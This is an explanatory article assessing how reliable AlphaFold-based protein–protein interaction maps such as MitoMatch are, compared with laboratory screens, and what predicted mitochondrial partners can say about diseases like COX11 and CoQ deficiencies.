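Researchers usually estimate a computational screen's precision from databases and random pairs. A more direct check is to put the predicted partners into living cells and see whether they bind. *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* (Lambourne, Yadav et al., 2026) tested thousands of predicted pairs of yeast and human proteins this way. The most confident predictions passed about as often as well-documented interactions, but most of these predictions were of interactions biologists already knew about.

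The study tested human predictions from Zhang and colleagues and yeast predictions from a similar search by Humphreys and colleagues (2022). It did not test MitoMatch, which appeared five months after *Nature Communications* accepted the paper in March 2026. Both searches combined RoseTTAFold with AlphaFold 2 and scored pairs by contact probability, whereas MitoMatch uses AFM's mean ipTM. But all three rely heavily on coevolution, so they probably share many weaknesses.

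### How often the predictions passed

The researchers tested the predictions with the yeast two-hybrid method, which misses most real interactions, so a pass rate of 20% does not mean that 80% of the predictions are wrong. A pass rate is informative only when compared with the pass rate of pairs known to bind.

For yeast, the controls were 108 documented pairs, drawn from interactions described in at least five papers, and 198 random pairs. Lambourne and colleagues built a new version of the assay, which detected 22% of the documented pairs and none of the random ones. If every predicted interaction were real, the assay should also detect about 22% of them, provided that they are no harder to detect than the documented ones.

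The researchers tested all 1,505 yeast predictions and got usable results for 1,196. Pairs with a contact probability below 0.95 passed significantly less often than the documented pairs. Above 0.95 the difference was not significant, so the researchers kept those 969 pairs as a reliable core. Humphreys and colleagues' list had included pairs with probabilities as low as 0.67, and more than a third of its pairs fell below the new cutoff.

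A lack of significant difference is a fairly lenient standard. The researchers had only 208 usable results for pairs scoring between 0.95 and 0.99, and those pairs may well be somewhat worse than the documented ones. The evidence is much firmer for pairs scoring above 0.99, of which 567 gave usable results and showed no sign of being worse than the documented pairs.

Lambourne and colleagues tested a random sample of 3,222 predicted human interactions with an older version of the assay. They compared the results with interactions from the literature that had at least two pieces of evidence, including one for direct binding. Because Zhang and colleagues had set different cutoffs for pairs with and without earlier evidence, they examined the two groups separately. They raised each cutoff until the predictions tested positive about as often as the literature pairs. This left 15,799 of the 17,849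 published predictions, or 89%. A disproportionate share of the removed pairs had never been reported before.

### How many of the predictions were new

Lambourne and colleagues then looked for each core pair in earlier data. They did the same for the pairs in two maps made entirely by yeast two-hybrid screening: a new map of yeast interactions, and HuRI, the human map that Gohil's laboratory also used as a database. The table counts each pair once, in the first row that applies.

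| Earlier evidence for the pair | Yeast, predicted | Yeast, laboratory | Human, predicted | Human, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the same two proteins | 407 | 135 | 2,380 | 374 |
| Structure of two related proteins | 225 | 93 | 5,681 | 1,419 |
| Good evidence of direct binding | 167 | 169 | 1,502 | 5,328 |
| Evidence of a shared complex only | 140 | 101 | 3,367 | 1,237 |
| None (strictly new) | 30 | 1,382 | 2,869 | 42,633 |
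| Total | 969 | 1,880 | 15,799 | 50,991 |

Only 3% of the yeast predictions were strictly new, compared with 74% of the pairs in the new laboratory map. Among the human predictions, 82% had some earlier evidence.

The new yeast pairs seem to be real interactions, not errors. The researchers screened almost every combination of 5,854 yeast proteins three times and kept a pair only if it passed two further tests. The pairs then passed two different binding assays about as often as well-supported pairs from the literature.

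The 46-fold gap between 1,382 and 30 probably makes AI look worse at discovery than it is. The laboratory screen covered nearly the whole yeast proteome, while Humphreys and colleagues' search covered only about a quarter of the possible pairs. Some of their candidates also came from existing experimental data, so those were unlikely to be new. The same was true of Zhang and colleagues' second search, which started from pairs already in databases. A comparison by Lambourne and colleagues gives a smaller gap. The predictions added 4% to the direct yeast interactions known when they came out, and the laboratory map added 15% to those known when it did. Lambourne and colleagues were comparing a rival approach with their own, since members of the group had produced HuRI and several earlier two-hybrid maps.

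Even so, the laboratory screen found more interactions, many of which AlphaFold seems unable to detect. The researchers ran AlphaFold 2 on 1,637 pairs from the new yeast map that had no structural model, and it produced a confident model for 237 of them (14%). Humphreys and colleagues' search had skipped 171 of these 237 because the proteins had too few known relatives, and had examined and rejected the other 66.

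One of the 237 models pairs Yjr015w, a yeast protein of unknown function, with Cyb5, which helps to make sterols. This pairing is the same kind of clue that MitoMatch offers for uncharacterized proteins, but here an experiment detected the interaction first and AlphaFold then supplied the structure. Lambourne and colleagues think AlphaFold is currently most useful for modeling interactions that experiments have already found.

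To decide which models to trust, the researchers counted the residue contacts with a predicted aligned error of 4 Å or less and required at least five. In a test on 44 documented and 198 random pairs, none with a known structure, this count separated the two groups better than four existing scores, including AFM's usual ranking score, which is mostly ipTM. With a cutoff strict enough to match the precision of the laboratory assays, the count recovered 37% of the documented pairs. They developed the count on these same reference sets, so it may perform worse on other pairs. Anyone could apply it to MitoMatch's 2,895 pairs using the error files that Gohil's laboratory has deposited.

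### Why contacts through short or floppy segments go missing

Many proteins bind through a short linear motif, a stretch of a few amino acids that usually lies in a floppy region and fits into a groove on the partner's folded domain. The AI searches often miss these contacts. Lambourne and colleagues sorted human interactions with experimental structures into 660 between two folded domains and 212 between a domain and a motif. The motif interactions were less than half as likely as the domain-domain ones to appear in the predicted human core. In yeast, too, the interactions that the AI search recovered tended to have larger interfaces than those it missed.

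There are several likely reasons. A motif touches its partner at only a few positions, so few columns of the alignment can change together. Floppy regions also tend to evolve quickly, so the same motif is hard to align across distant species. When one domain binds similar motifs in dozens of proteins, its groove cannot change to fit one of them better without binding the others less tightly, so there may be little coevolution to detect. Many of these contacts are also brief, so experimental structures contain relatively few of them, and a neural network has fewer examples to learn from.

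Motifs affect the shape of the whole map because proteins with very many partners, known as hubs, commonly bind them through floppy regions. The yeast predictions lacked such hubs and formed many small, separate groups, and the researchers showed that this was not due to the map's small size. Known structures form a similarly fragmented network, so the predictions seem to reproduce the bias of the structures they are based on and, for interface size, to strengthen it.

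MitoMatch probably has the same gap, since AFM's scores also favour larger interfaces, and floppy regions around a motif can lower the ipTM. The 16 uncharacterized proteins with no predicted partner may bind through motifs, so their absence from the map doesn't mean they have no partners. MitoMatch is also weak on import receptors, because they recognize a short targeting signal on each of the many proteins they let in.

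### What the results imply for MitoMatch's new pairs

Of MitoMatch's confident predictions, 57% were new, compared with 3% and 18% for two other AI searches, partly because the studies defined "known" differently. Lambourne and colleagues counted a pair as known if two related proteins had a joint structure, and such pairs make up 36% of their human core. Swaminathan and colleagues counted a pair as known if it appeared in any of six databases. Some of their roughly 1,650 new pairs would probably not count as new under Lambourne's definition, particularly pairs of ancient enzymes whose bacterial relatives crystallographers have already studied.

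Another explanation is that experiments have covered the mitochondrion badly, partly because standard two-hybrid screens handle membrane proteins poorly. Even basic facts about these proteins are often missing. *MitoAtlas* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the protein database UniProt describes how 134 inner-membrane and 61 outer-membrane mitochondrial proteins are threaded through the membrane, but cites specific publications for only 52 of the inner-membrane proteins and 10 of the outer-membrane ones. If biologists often don't know which way round a protein sits in the membrane, they may also have missed many of its partners.

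MitoMatch has more than half as many new pairs as the whole human core in the laboratory assessment, from about 6% as many proteins. One possible explanation is that its cutoff lets in more errors. MitoMatch uses an ipTM cutoff of 0.5 for every pair, whereas Zhang and colleagues usually required a contact probability close to 0.99 for pairs without earlier evidence. A larger share of mitochondrial protein pairs interact, which justifies a looser cutoff, but it is hard to say how much looser.

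Tests on viral proteins suggest that MitoMatch's ipTM cutoff of 0.5 is low. *Systematic Validation of AlphaFold-Predicted Interactomes with LUCIA*, a preprint, reports AlphaFold models of 23,215 protein pairs from three herpesviruses. The researchers tested 83 high-confidence herpes simplex virus 1 pairs with a cell-free binding assay and confirmed 23 new interactions. At an ipTM of 0.80 or above, 77% of predictions were correct by this measure. That percentage does not carry over directly to MitoMatch, because viral proteins differ from mitochondrial ones and the assay may have missed some real interactions. But MitoMatch's claimed precision is higher, at 85%, despite its much lower cutoff.

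In the virus work, the researchers also changed amino acids where AlphaFold predicted that two viral proteins, UL42 and UL8, touch. The changes greatly weakened binding in the test tube, and the virus could no longer replicate in cells. No one has yet tested the COA4–COX11 prediction this way.

The existing MitoMatch data could help distinguish between the two explanations. If the new pairs result from gaps in the experiments, they should be most common among membrane proteins. If they result from errors, they should also be common among soluble matrix proteins, and many should score just above 0.5. The scores alone would not be enough to distinguish them, because weak or brief interactions are harder both for laboratories to detect and for AFM to predict. I suspect both explanations are partly right.

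#### An upper limit on the errors

If every known pair is real, about 26% of the roughly 1,650 new pairs are false at the published FDR. This figure is an upper limit. The calculation is not from the paper, and the table repeats it for two other FDR values.

| Overall FDR | False pairs in the map | Share of new pairs that are false, at most | New pairs that are real, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 | 18% | 1,360 |
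| 15% (the published figure) | 430 | 26% | 1,220 |
| 27% (estimated from the copper test and the size of the map) | 780 | 47% | 870 |

The true share is probably a little below the limit, because some of the known pairs must be false too. Public databases list about 200,000 pairs of yeast proteins, but estimates of how many touch range from 20,000 to 40,000. When Lambourne and colleagues tested samples of the listed pairs, the pass rates for most categories were closer to the rate for random pairs than to the rate for documented ones. A database entry and a high AFM score together are much better evidence than the entry alone, but they do not guarantee contact.

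At the published FDR, a biologist who picks a new pair at random has about a three-in-four chance of a real interaction. At an FDR of 27%, the chance is close to one in two. That is still much better than picking any two mitochondrial proteins, and 870 real new contacts would be a substantial discovery. But those odds are a poor basis for a long project on one pair without a quick binding test first.

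A laboratory could measure the error rate by testing a random sample of the new pairs. With an assay that detects 22% of real interactions, about 16% of the sample should pass if 26% of the new pairs are false, and about 12% if 47% are false. Telling these two rates apart reliably would take roughly 450 new pairs, plus many established mitochondrial interactions to measure the assay's sensitivity for such proteins. These are rough estimates, but the sample would be far smaller than the 3,222 human pairs in the 2026 assessment. Finding an assay that works for membrane proteins would be harder than testing that many pairs.

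### Experimental maps that could check MitoMatch

Several laboratories have mapped mitochondrial proteins in large-scale experiments. Swaminathan and colleagues cite one such map, of yeast, but they do not compare MitoMatch with it or any of the maps below in their main text. These maps could help identify unlikely pairs and support plausible ones, although they don't prove that two proteins are in contact.

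#### Maps of which proteins are close together

The oldest of these maps is *A High-Density Human Mitochondrial Proximity Interaction Network* (2020). The researchers fused 100 proteins from all parts of the mitochondrion to the labelling enzyme BioID and recorded 15,626 proximity interactions among 1,465 proteins. Earlier annotations listed only 528 of these proteins as mitochondrial. Many of the rest may be true neighbours, since fusion proteins in the outer membrane labelled proteins in the cytosol and in the membranes of other organelles.

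A proximity map covers only pairs that include a bait. Even if all 100 baits were in MitoMatch's list, they would appear in only about 107,000 of the 630,003 screened pairs, or 17%, so a pair missing from the proximity map was usually not tested.

MitoAtlas, a newer proximity map posted as a preprint in April 2026, is designed mainly to locate proteins. Kang and colleagues used 42 baits, 38 of them in mitochondria, with two kinds of labelling enzyme. They identified the labelled proteins and the exact amino acids that carried the label, 13,440 of them. A protein that spans the inner membrane may carry labels from matrix baits on one part and from intermembrane-space baits on another, which shows the side of the membrane each part is on.

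The researchers located 861 mitochondrial proteins this way and worked out how 196 of them cross the inner or outer membrane. MitoCarta3.0 does not give this orientation. It places all 44 subunits of respiratory complex I in the inner membrane, while MitoAtlas separates those that face the matrix from those that face the intermembrane space. A MitoMatch user could therefore reject a model in which a matrix protein touches the end of a membrane protein that lies outside the matrix, even though the two proteins' locations in MitoCarta3.0 are consistent with the model.

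MitoAtlas also classifies 160 proteins as mitochondrial that are absent from MitoCarta3.0. If these placements are right, MitoMatch has no information on 160 mitochondrial proteins. The estimated error rate for placements is below 5% in the matrix and the intermembrane space but 13% in the outer membrane, where cytosolic proteins are easily mistaken for membrane proteins.

Kang and colleagues also propose 47 protein interactions, including one between the membrane protein LETM1 and the enzyme citrate synthase. They found these by combining the labelling patterns of individual baits with AFM models. If MitoMatch contains the same pairs, the labelling would be independent evidence for them, but the agreement between the two sets of models would add little evidence because both come from AFM.

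#### Maps of which proteins travel together

In *MARIGOLD and MitoCIAO, two searchable compendia to visualize and functionalize protein complexes*, Rigoni, Calvo and colleagues (2025) used complexome profiling on mitochondria from mouse hearts. They cut each gel lane into 25 slices and measured the proteins in every slice. MARIGOLD shows where each of 627 proteins appeared across the slices, and MitoCIAO calculates how closely the patterns of any two proteins match.

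The researchers ran the experiment on three sets of mitochondria. The first was left untreated. The second received cBID, a protein that opens the outer membrane during cell death and also reshapes the folds of the inner membrane. The third received a mutant cBID that only opens the outer membrane. If two proteins leave the same slices when the folds change shape, that is stronger evidence that they share a complex than if they only appear in the same slices in healthy mitochondria.

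MitoCIAO recovered most of the known partners of MIC60, a protein that shapes the inner membrane. It also helped show that ATAD3A belongs to two different complexes. One contains OPA1, which maintains the inner folds, and the other contains proteins of the mitochondrial ribosome. A MitoMatch entry lists a protein's partners without showing which are present at the same time, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two complexes.

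Each lane has only 25 slices, so unrelated complexes can easily end up in the same slice. For OPA1, MitoCIAO returned 56 candidate partners that matched under all three conditions, and another 42 that matched except when the folds changed shape. The 627 proteins form 196,251 possible pairs, and thousands could match by chance at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. MitoCIAO would therefore be more useful for checking an existing prediction than for finding a partner without one. The difference in species is only a minor obstacle, since nearly all of MitoMatch's pairs have counterparts in mouse.

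A 2026 preprint, *Super-resolution complexome of human mitochondria elucidates translocase, morphology and OXPHOS networks*, applies complexome profiling to human cells at much finer resolution. It reports more than 7,000 peaks, each a point on the gel where a mitochondrial protein is concentrated. One protein can have several peaks because it can belong to several complexes. The measurements are precise enough to distinguish the permanent members of some complexes, such as the one that makes ATP, from regulators that attach to only some copies.

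This is probably the best existing experimental resource for checking MitoMatch, since it covers human proteins without needing a bait for each one. A predicted interaction is considerably more believable if the two proteins share a peak with few other proteins. The test is much less useful for rejecting pairs, because two proteins that never share a peak may still interact briefly, as many of the copper-delivery proteins seem to.

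#### The yeast interactome

In yeast, Jessulat and colleagues tagged 740 mitochondrial proteins, pulled each one out of respiring cells, and identified what came with it. They also separated mitochondrial extracts into fractions and looked for proteins that stayed together. Together, the two methods gave 13,716 associations, which they grouped into 556 complexes, including some with factors involved in making coenzyme Q.

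They then used the yeast results to predict 852,146 mitochondrial interactions across 271 genomes, and confirmed some key ones in human cells and mouse brain. The 13,716 associations in yeast are a better test of MitoMatch than this larger set, because most of the larger set is inferred from evolution.

The comparison would be fairly easy to make. Of MitoMatch's human pairs, 383 have counterparts in yeast, and AFM predicted contact for about 170 of those and no contact for about 213. If AFM's predictions separate real yeast pairs from false ones, the 170 should appear among the experimental associations clearly more often than the 213. Chance matches should be uncommon, because the 740 tagged proteins form about 273,000 pairs and the associations could make up at most 5% of them. The 213 are a much fairer control than random pairs because they also come from MitoMatch and from proteins old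 enough to have yeast counterparts, whereas almost any list of mitochondrial partners would look good against random pairs.

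## What a predicted partner can say about disease

In announcing MitoMatch, Texas A&M said that the map points to new targets for treating disease. Mitochondrial proteins are a good place to look for such targets because almost 30% of these proteins have known disease-causing mutations, according to Swaminathan and colleagues. Swaminathan and colleagues cite reviews from 2012 and 2016, which may explain why other counts are higher, at about 400 genes.

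The paper reports no experiments on patients, drugs or animals, and its experiments in yeast and human cells did not test a mutation from a patient.

The word "target" can also mislead, because it usually means a protein that a drug binds and often blocks. In most of the inherited diseases discussed here, the patient has too little of a working protein, so blocking it would make the disease worse. The treatments doctors have tried supply something the cell lacks, such as copper or a building block of CoQ.

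### From a contact to a treatment

A predicted contact is several steps away from a treatment, and MitoMatch helps mainly with the early ones.

| What researchers need to establish | Typical evidence | What MitoMatch provides |
|---|---|---|
| The proteins touch in the cell | Binding tests, with and without changes to the interface | A prediction, which is less reliable for new pairs |
| The contact has a known function | Experiments on cells that lack one of the proteins | A clue to the pathway |
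| The patient's mutation disrupts the contact | Tests of the mutated protein or the patient's cells | A structure in which to locate the mutation |
| A treatment can compensate | Tests in cells and animals, then in patients | No direct evidence |

The map may be most useful when doctors are still looking for the cause of a patient's illness. Sequencing often finds rare changes in several genes, and a gene deserves a closer look if its protein binds a known disease protein. For example, Zhang and colleagues predicted that C8orf82, a protein of unknown function, binds ETFA and ETFB, which together form a mitochondrial electron carrier. If a patient seemed to have a faulty carrier but normal ETFA and ETFB genes, C8orf82 would be a sensible gene to check.

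COA4 is a similar candidate. Human cells without it have much less COX11, so a child with signs of COX11 deficiency and two normal copies of the COX11 gene might have a fault in COA4. The prediction would only move COA4 up the list of genes to check. Doctors would still need to find a damaging mutation and show that restoring COA4 corrects the defect in the patient's cells.

### Mutations at an interface

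Many disease mutations replace one amino acid with another. The change can make the protein misfold, disable its active site or weaken its binding to a partner. A structural model of the two proteins bound together helps distinguish these effects. If the affected amino acid is exposed when the protein is alone but covered when the partner binds, the mutation may weaken binding. If it is buried inside its own protein, misfolding is a simpler explanation.

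A MitoMatch user can make this check with the downloadable models, after confirming that the predicted aligned error is low in that part of the interface. Running AFM again on the mutated sequence would probably reveal little, because one changed amino acid barely changes the alignment of related sequences. AFM may therefore return the same model even if the real proteins no longer bind.

Zhang and colleagues mapped about 16,000 of the disease-associated single-amino-acid changes they examined (15.3%) to known or predicted interfaces. Of their 17,849 predicted interactions, 4,950 had at least one such change at the interface. They conclude that disrupted interactions are a common cause of genetic disease.

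A mutation's location at an interface does not establish that it causes disease by disrupting the interaction, because interfaces cover a substantial part of many proteins. Suppose a protein has 400 amino acids, 60 of them at an interface, and 20 known disease mutations. If the mutations were scattered at random, three would fall at the interface on average, and four or more would fall there about one time in three. It would help to know the share of harmless mutations that fall at the same interfaces, but the main text does not report it. Even if disease mutations were overrepresented there, some might cause disease by disrupting folding instead, since interface residues may also help the protein fold.

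Predicted interfaces can also lead to circular reasoning. Zhang and colleagues predicted that GPR143, a receptor in pigment cells, binds the protein HPS1. Four GPR143 mutations associated with ocular albinism lie at the predicted interface. They count this as support for the prediction, and it is reasonable weak evidence. But a doctor who then cites the interface to explain how the four mutations cause albinism is using the same observation twice.

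Many disease mutations can be explained without knowing how the affected protein binds its partner. COX20, for example, is an assembly factor that both MitoMatch and Zhang and colleagues pair with COX2. People with two faulty copies of its gene typically develop weak muscle tone, poor coordination or nerve damage in childhood. *Mitochondrial Complex IV Deficiency Nuclear Type 11* (Kuchina, Borovikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a man with a mutation that removes the signal to start making COX20. A model of COX20 bound to COX2 doesn't help interpret that mutation, though it could help with one that swaps a single amino acid.

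### COX11 deficiency

Inherited COX11 defects are extremely rare. *More than Just Bread and Wine*, a review of what researchers have learned about such diseases from yeast, lists three patients. The first had two copies of the A244P mutation and died within a year of birth. The second had a milder illness, even though both copies of the gene carried a mutation that cuts the protein short.

The third was an 11-year-old girl, studied in detail in *Novel COX11 Mutations Associated with Mitochondrial Disorder* (Caron-Godon, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023). By 17 months she had weak muscle tone, tremor and poor balance, and scans later showed brain lesions that came and went. She had inherited a different COX11 mutation from each parent. P247T replaces one amino acid, and T256Nfs\*8 replaces the last 21 with seven others.

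The researchers used a structural model to estimate how much each mutation destabilizes the pair that two copies of COX11 form to hold copper. A higher number in the table means a less stable pair. They also made yeast versions of the girl's two mutations.

| COX11 mutation | Predicted loss of stability (kcal/mol) | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| A244P | 2.2 | A child with two copies died within a year |
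| P247T | 3.4 | Yeast with the equivalent change respired normally |
| T256Nfs\*8 | 9.8 | Yeast with a similar truncation could not respire |

As expected, the model correctly picked out the truncation as the most damaging. It did less well with the other two, rating the mutation from the fatal case as the milder one. The comparison is loose, because one result comes from a child and the other from yeast, but it shows why doctors should not rely on a predicted loss of stability alone. P247T remains a variant of uncertain significance by the standard clinical criteria. Caron-Godon and colleagues think it leaves COX11 partly working, which would help explain why the girl's illness was milder than the fatal case.

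All three mutations lie away from the site where COX11 holds copper, so the laboratory could check whether any of them is at the predicted contact with COA4. If one is, it could repeat its co-IP with the mutated COX11 to see whether COA4 still comes down with it. P247T looks like a poor candidate because yeast needs Coa4 to respire normally, yet the equivalent yeast mutation caused no detectable problem.

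COX11 deficiency has no established treatment. The researchers who identified the first two patients found that the patients' cells made too little ATP and that adding CoQ10 corrected this. They had not expected this result, because COX11 has no known role in making CoQ. Caron-Godon and colleagues planned to test CoQ10 for the girl, whose cells were unusually sensitive to oxidative damage. CoQ10 also works as an antioxidant, so the benefit does not imply that COX11 interacts with any of the proteins that make CoQ10.

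### Delivering copper with elesclomol

Ordinary copper supplements have not worked well in patients with faults in copper delivery, although copper seems a more obvious treatment. Gohil's laboratory has spent years studying elesclomol, a former cancer drug candidate that binds copper and carries it across membranes. Most of the clinical experience with elesclomol is in Menkes disease, which usually kills in early childhood. In this disease, mutations in a copper transporter called ATP7A deprive much of the body of copper.

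*Elesclomol-copper therapy improves neurodevelopment in two children with Menkes disease* (Godoy-Molina, Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which Gohil co-wrote, describes weekly injections of elesclomol with copper. The first boy began at 20 months, when he scored below the fifth percentile in every area of development except understanding language. Within ten months his thinking, speech and fine motor skills were in the normal range. The second child began at two months, adjusted for premature birth. At 29 months he was still in the normal range for everything except gross motor skills.

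Both children also received copper histidinate, an older form of injected copper, on the other six days of the week. In *Concerns regarding the safety and efficacy of ES-Cu-Captisol for Menkes disease* (2026), Kaler calculated that elesclomol supplied only 7.7% of the first child's weekly copper and 4.5% of the second's. Kaler, who has treated more than 150 patients with copper histidinate, argues that copper histidinate alone could explain the results. Kaler also notes that the elesclomol injections killed fat tissue under the skin. Gohil and two co-authors have published a reply.

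Elesclomol could still help despite the small share of copper, because it may take copper to places that copper histidinate cannot reach. But the two children received both treatments, so it's impossible to tell from their cases which one helped. The evidence for copper histidinate is much stronger, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in January 2026. In the trials behind the approval, nearly half of the treated children lived beyond six years, compared with none of the untreated children, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA approves Zycubo for treatment of Menkes disease in children* (2026).

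Elesclomol could succeed in Menkes disease without suiting every copper disorder. Gohil's laboratory found a clear exception in SLC25A3, a protein that moves copper across the inner mitochondrial membrane and whose mutations can cause heart failure. Texas A&M AgriLife's *New insight into how cells manage copper could guide treatments* (2026) reports that heart cells lacking the SLC25A3 gene got sicker when the researchers gave them elesclomol with copper. Elesclomol released copper in the matrix, but without SLC25A3 the copper could not get out to the enzyme that needed it and built up to toxic levels. Two compounds that release copper elsewhere in the cell partly rescued the cells.

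*Copper, cuproptosis, and cancer* notes that earlier experiments showed SLC25A3 carrying copper into the matrix, so the protein may work in both directions. Whether or not it does, a doctor would need to know which step had failed before choosing a drug.

MitoMatch also links COA4 and COX11, but the link doesn't show that their defects might need different treatments. Extra copper partly restores respiration in yeast without Coa4, but it did not help human cells without COX11, probably because nothing else can pass the copper to COX1. A patient with a COA4 defect might therefore benefit from elesclomol, while one with no working COX11 probably would not. This is only a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from different species.

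### COQ7 deficiency and substitute building blocks

Severe defects in COQ7, which acts near the end of CoQ synthesis, can be fatal. *A fatal case of COQ7‐associated primary coenzyme Q10 deficiency* (Kwong, Chiu and colleagues, 2019) describes a baby who had disease of the brain, muscles, kidneys and heart and died in early infancy.

Oral CoQ10 is the obvious treatment, but the gut absorbs it poorly and little of it reaches the brain. *Bypass Treatments for Primary Coenzyme Q10 Deficiency* (Mantle, Cufflin and Hargreaves, 2026) reviews the alternative of giving cells a small molecule that lets them skip the broken step. Cells normally build CoQ from a simple ring called 4-hydroxybenzoic acid (4-HB). A similar molecule, 2,4-dihydroxybenzoic acid (2,4-DHB), already has the hydroxyl group that COQ7 would add. The other enzymes can attach a tail to it and turn it into normal CoQ.

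Whether this works depends on the mutation. In skin cells from a patient with the severe COQ7 mutation V141E, 2,4-DHB restored CoQ production and improved mitochondrial function. It did not help cells with L111P, a milder mutation, probably because L111P leaves COQ7 partly active and 2,4-DHB outcompetes the 4-HB that these cells could still have used. A model of COQ7 with its partners would not have predicted this difference, which depends on how much activity the enzyme has left.

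A map of contacts could be more relevant to a second condition for bypass treatments. Mantle and colleagues write that these treatments generally need the cluster of CoQ enzymes, complex Q, to remain stable. They may work for a mutation that disables one enzyme but fail for one that breaks up the cluster.

The review's clearest example is COQ4. Neither 2,4-DHB nor a similar compound, vanillic acid, helped cells that lacked it. Mantle and colleagues attribute this mainly to COQ4's role in holding the cluster together. But COQ4 also removes a carboxyl group from the ring, and both compounds still have that group, so they would not bypass the missing reaction even if the cluster were intact.

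Mice with faulty Coq9 provide better evidence. Two strains with different mutations responded differently to 2,4-DHB, and *Biosynthesis, Deficiency, and Supplementation of Coenzyme Q* suggests that the condition of the cluster was probably the reason. In follow-up work on one strain, however, the benefit seemed to come from lowering a potentially toxic intermediate rather than from making more CoQ.

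In principle, a doctor could use predicted contacts to guess whether a mutation threatens the cluster. For COQ7 and COQ9, an experimental structure already exists, so AFM's model adds little. The predicted contact between COQ4 and COQ7 would be more useful, if it is real. But 2,4-DHB partly restored CoQ production in mice whose Coq7 gene was switched off, so the cluster can apparently still partly function without any contacts to Coq7. A mutation at the COQ4-COQ7 interface would therefore be a poor reason to rule out treatment with 2,4-DHB. Testing the compound on the patient's own skin cells would give a more direct answer.

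### A structural model that led to a treatment

COQ2 deficiency shows how a structural model can lead to treating a patient, although the model was of a single protein, not a pair. COQ2 joins 4-HB to the tail of CoQ. Researchers modeled it on the known structure of a related microbial protein and marked the positions of disease mutations. Many were along a channel that seemed to guide 4-HB to the active site. That suggested treating patients simply by supplying so much 4-HB that enough would get through a damaged channel.

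In *Preclinical and first-in-human evidence of 4-hydroxybenzoic acid for mitochondrial COQ2 deficiency*, Distelmaier, Corral-Sarasa and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in mice with a mutation that normally kills them around birth. Mice given 4-HB throughout life stayed healthy. Those taken off it at 90 days had gradual brain deterioration. Most mice given CoQ10 instead of 4-HB died before they were a month old.

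The researchers then tested 4-HB on skin cells from a three-year-old boy who had barely responded to high doses of CoQ10. It raised CoQ10 levels in the cells, so they treated him with it. Over six months his kidneys stopped leaking protein, the CoQ10 in his blood gradually rose, and his movement and speech improved. A child his age would be expected to gain some skills anyway, so the change in his kidneys is stronger evidence that the treatment helped. There was only one patient and no control group, and Distelmaier and colleagues call for further clinical studies.
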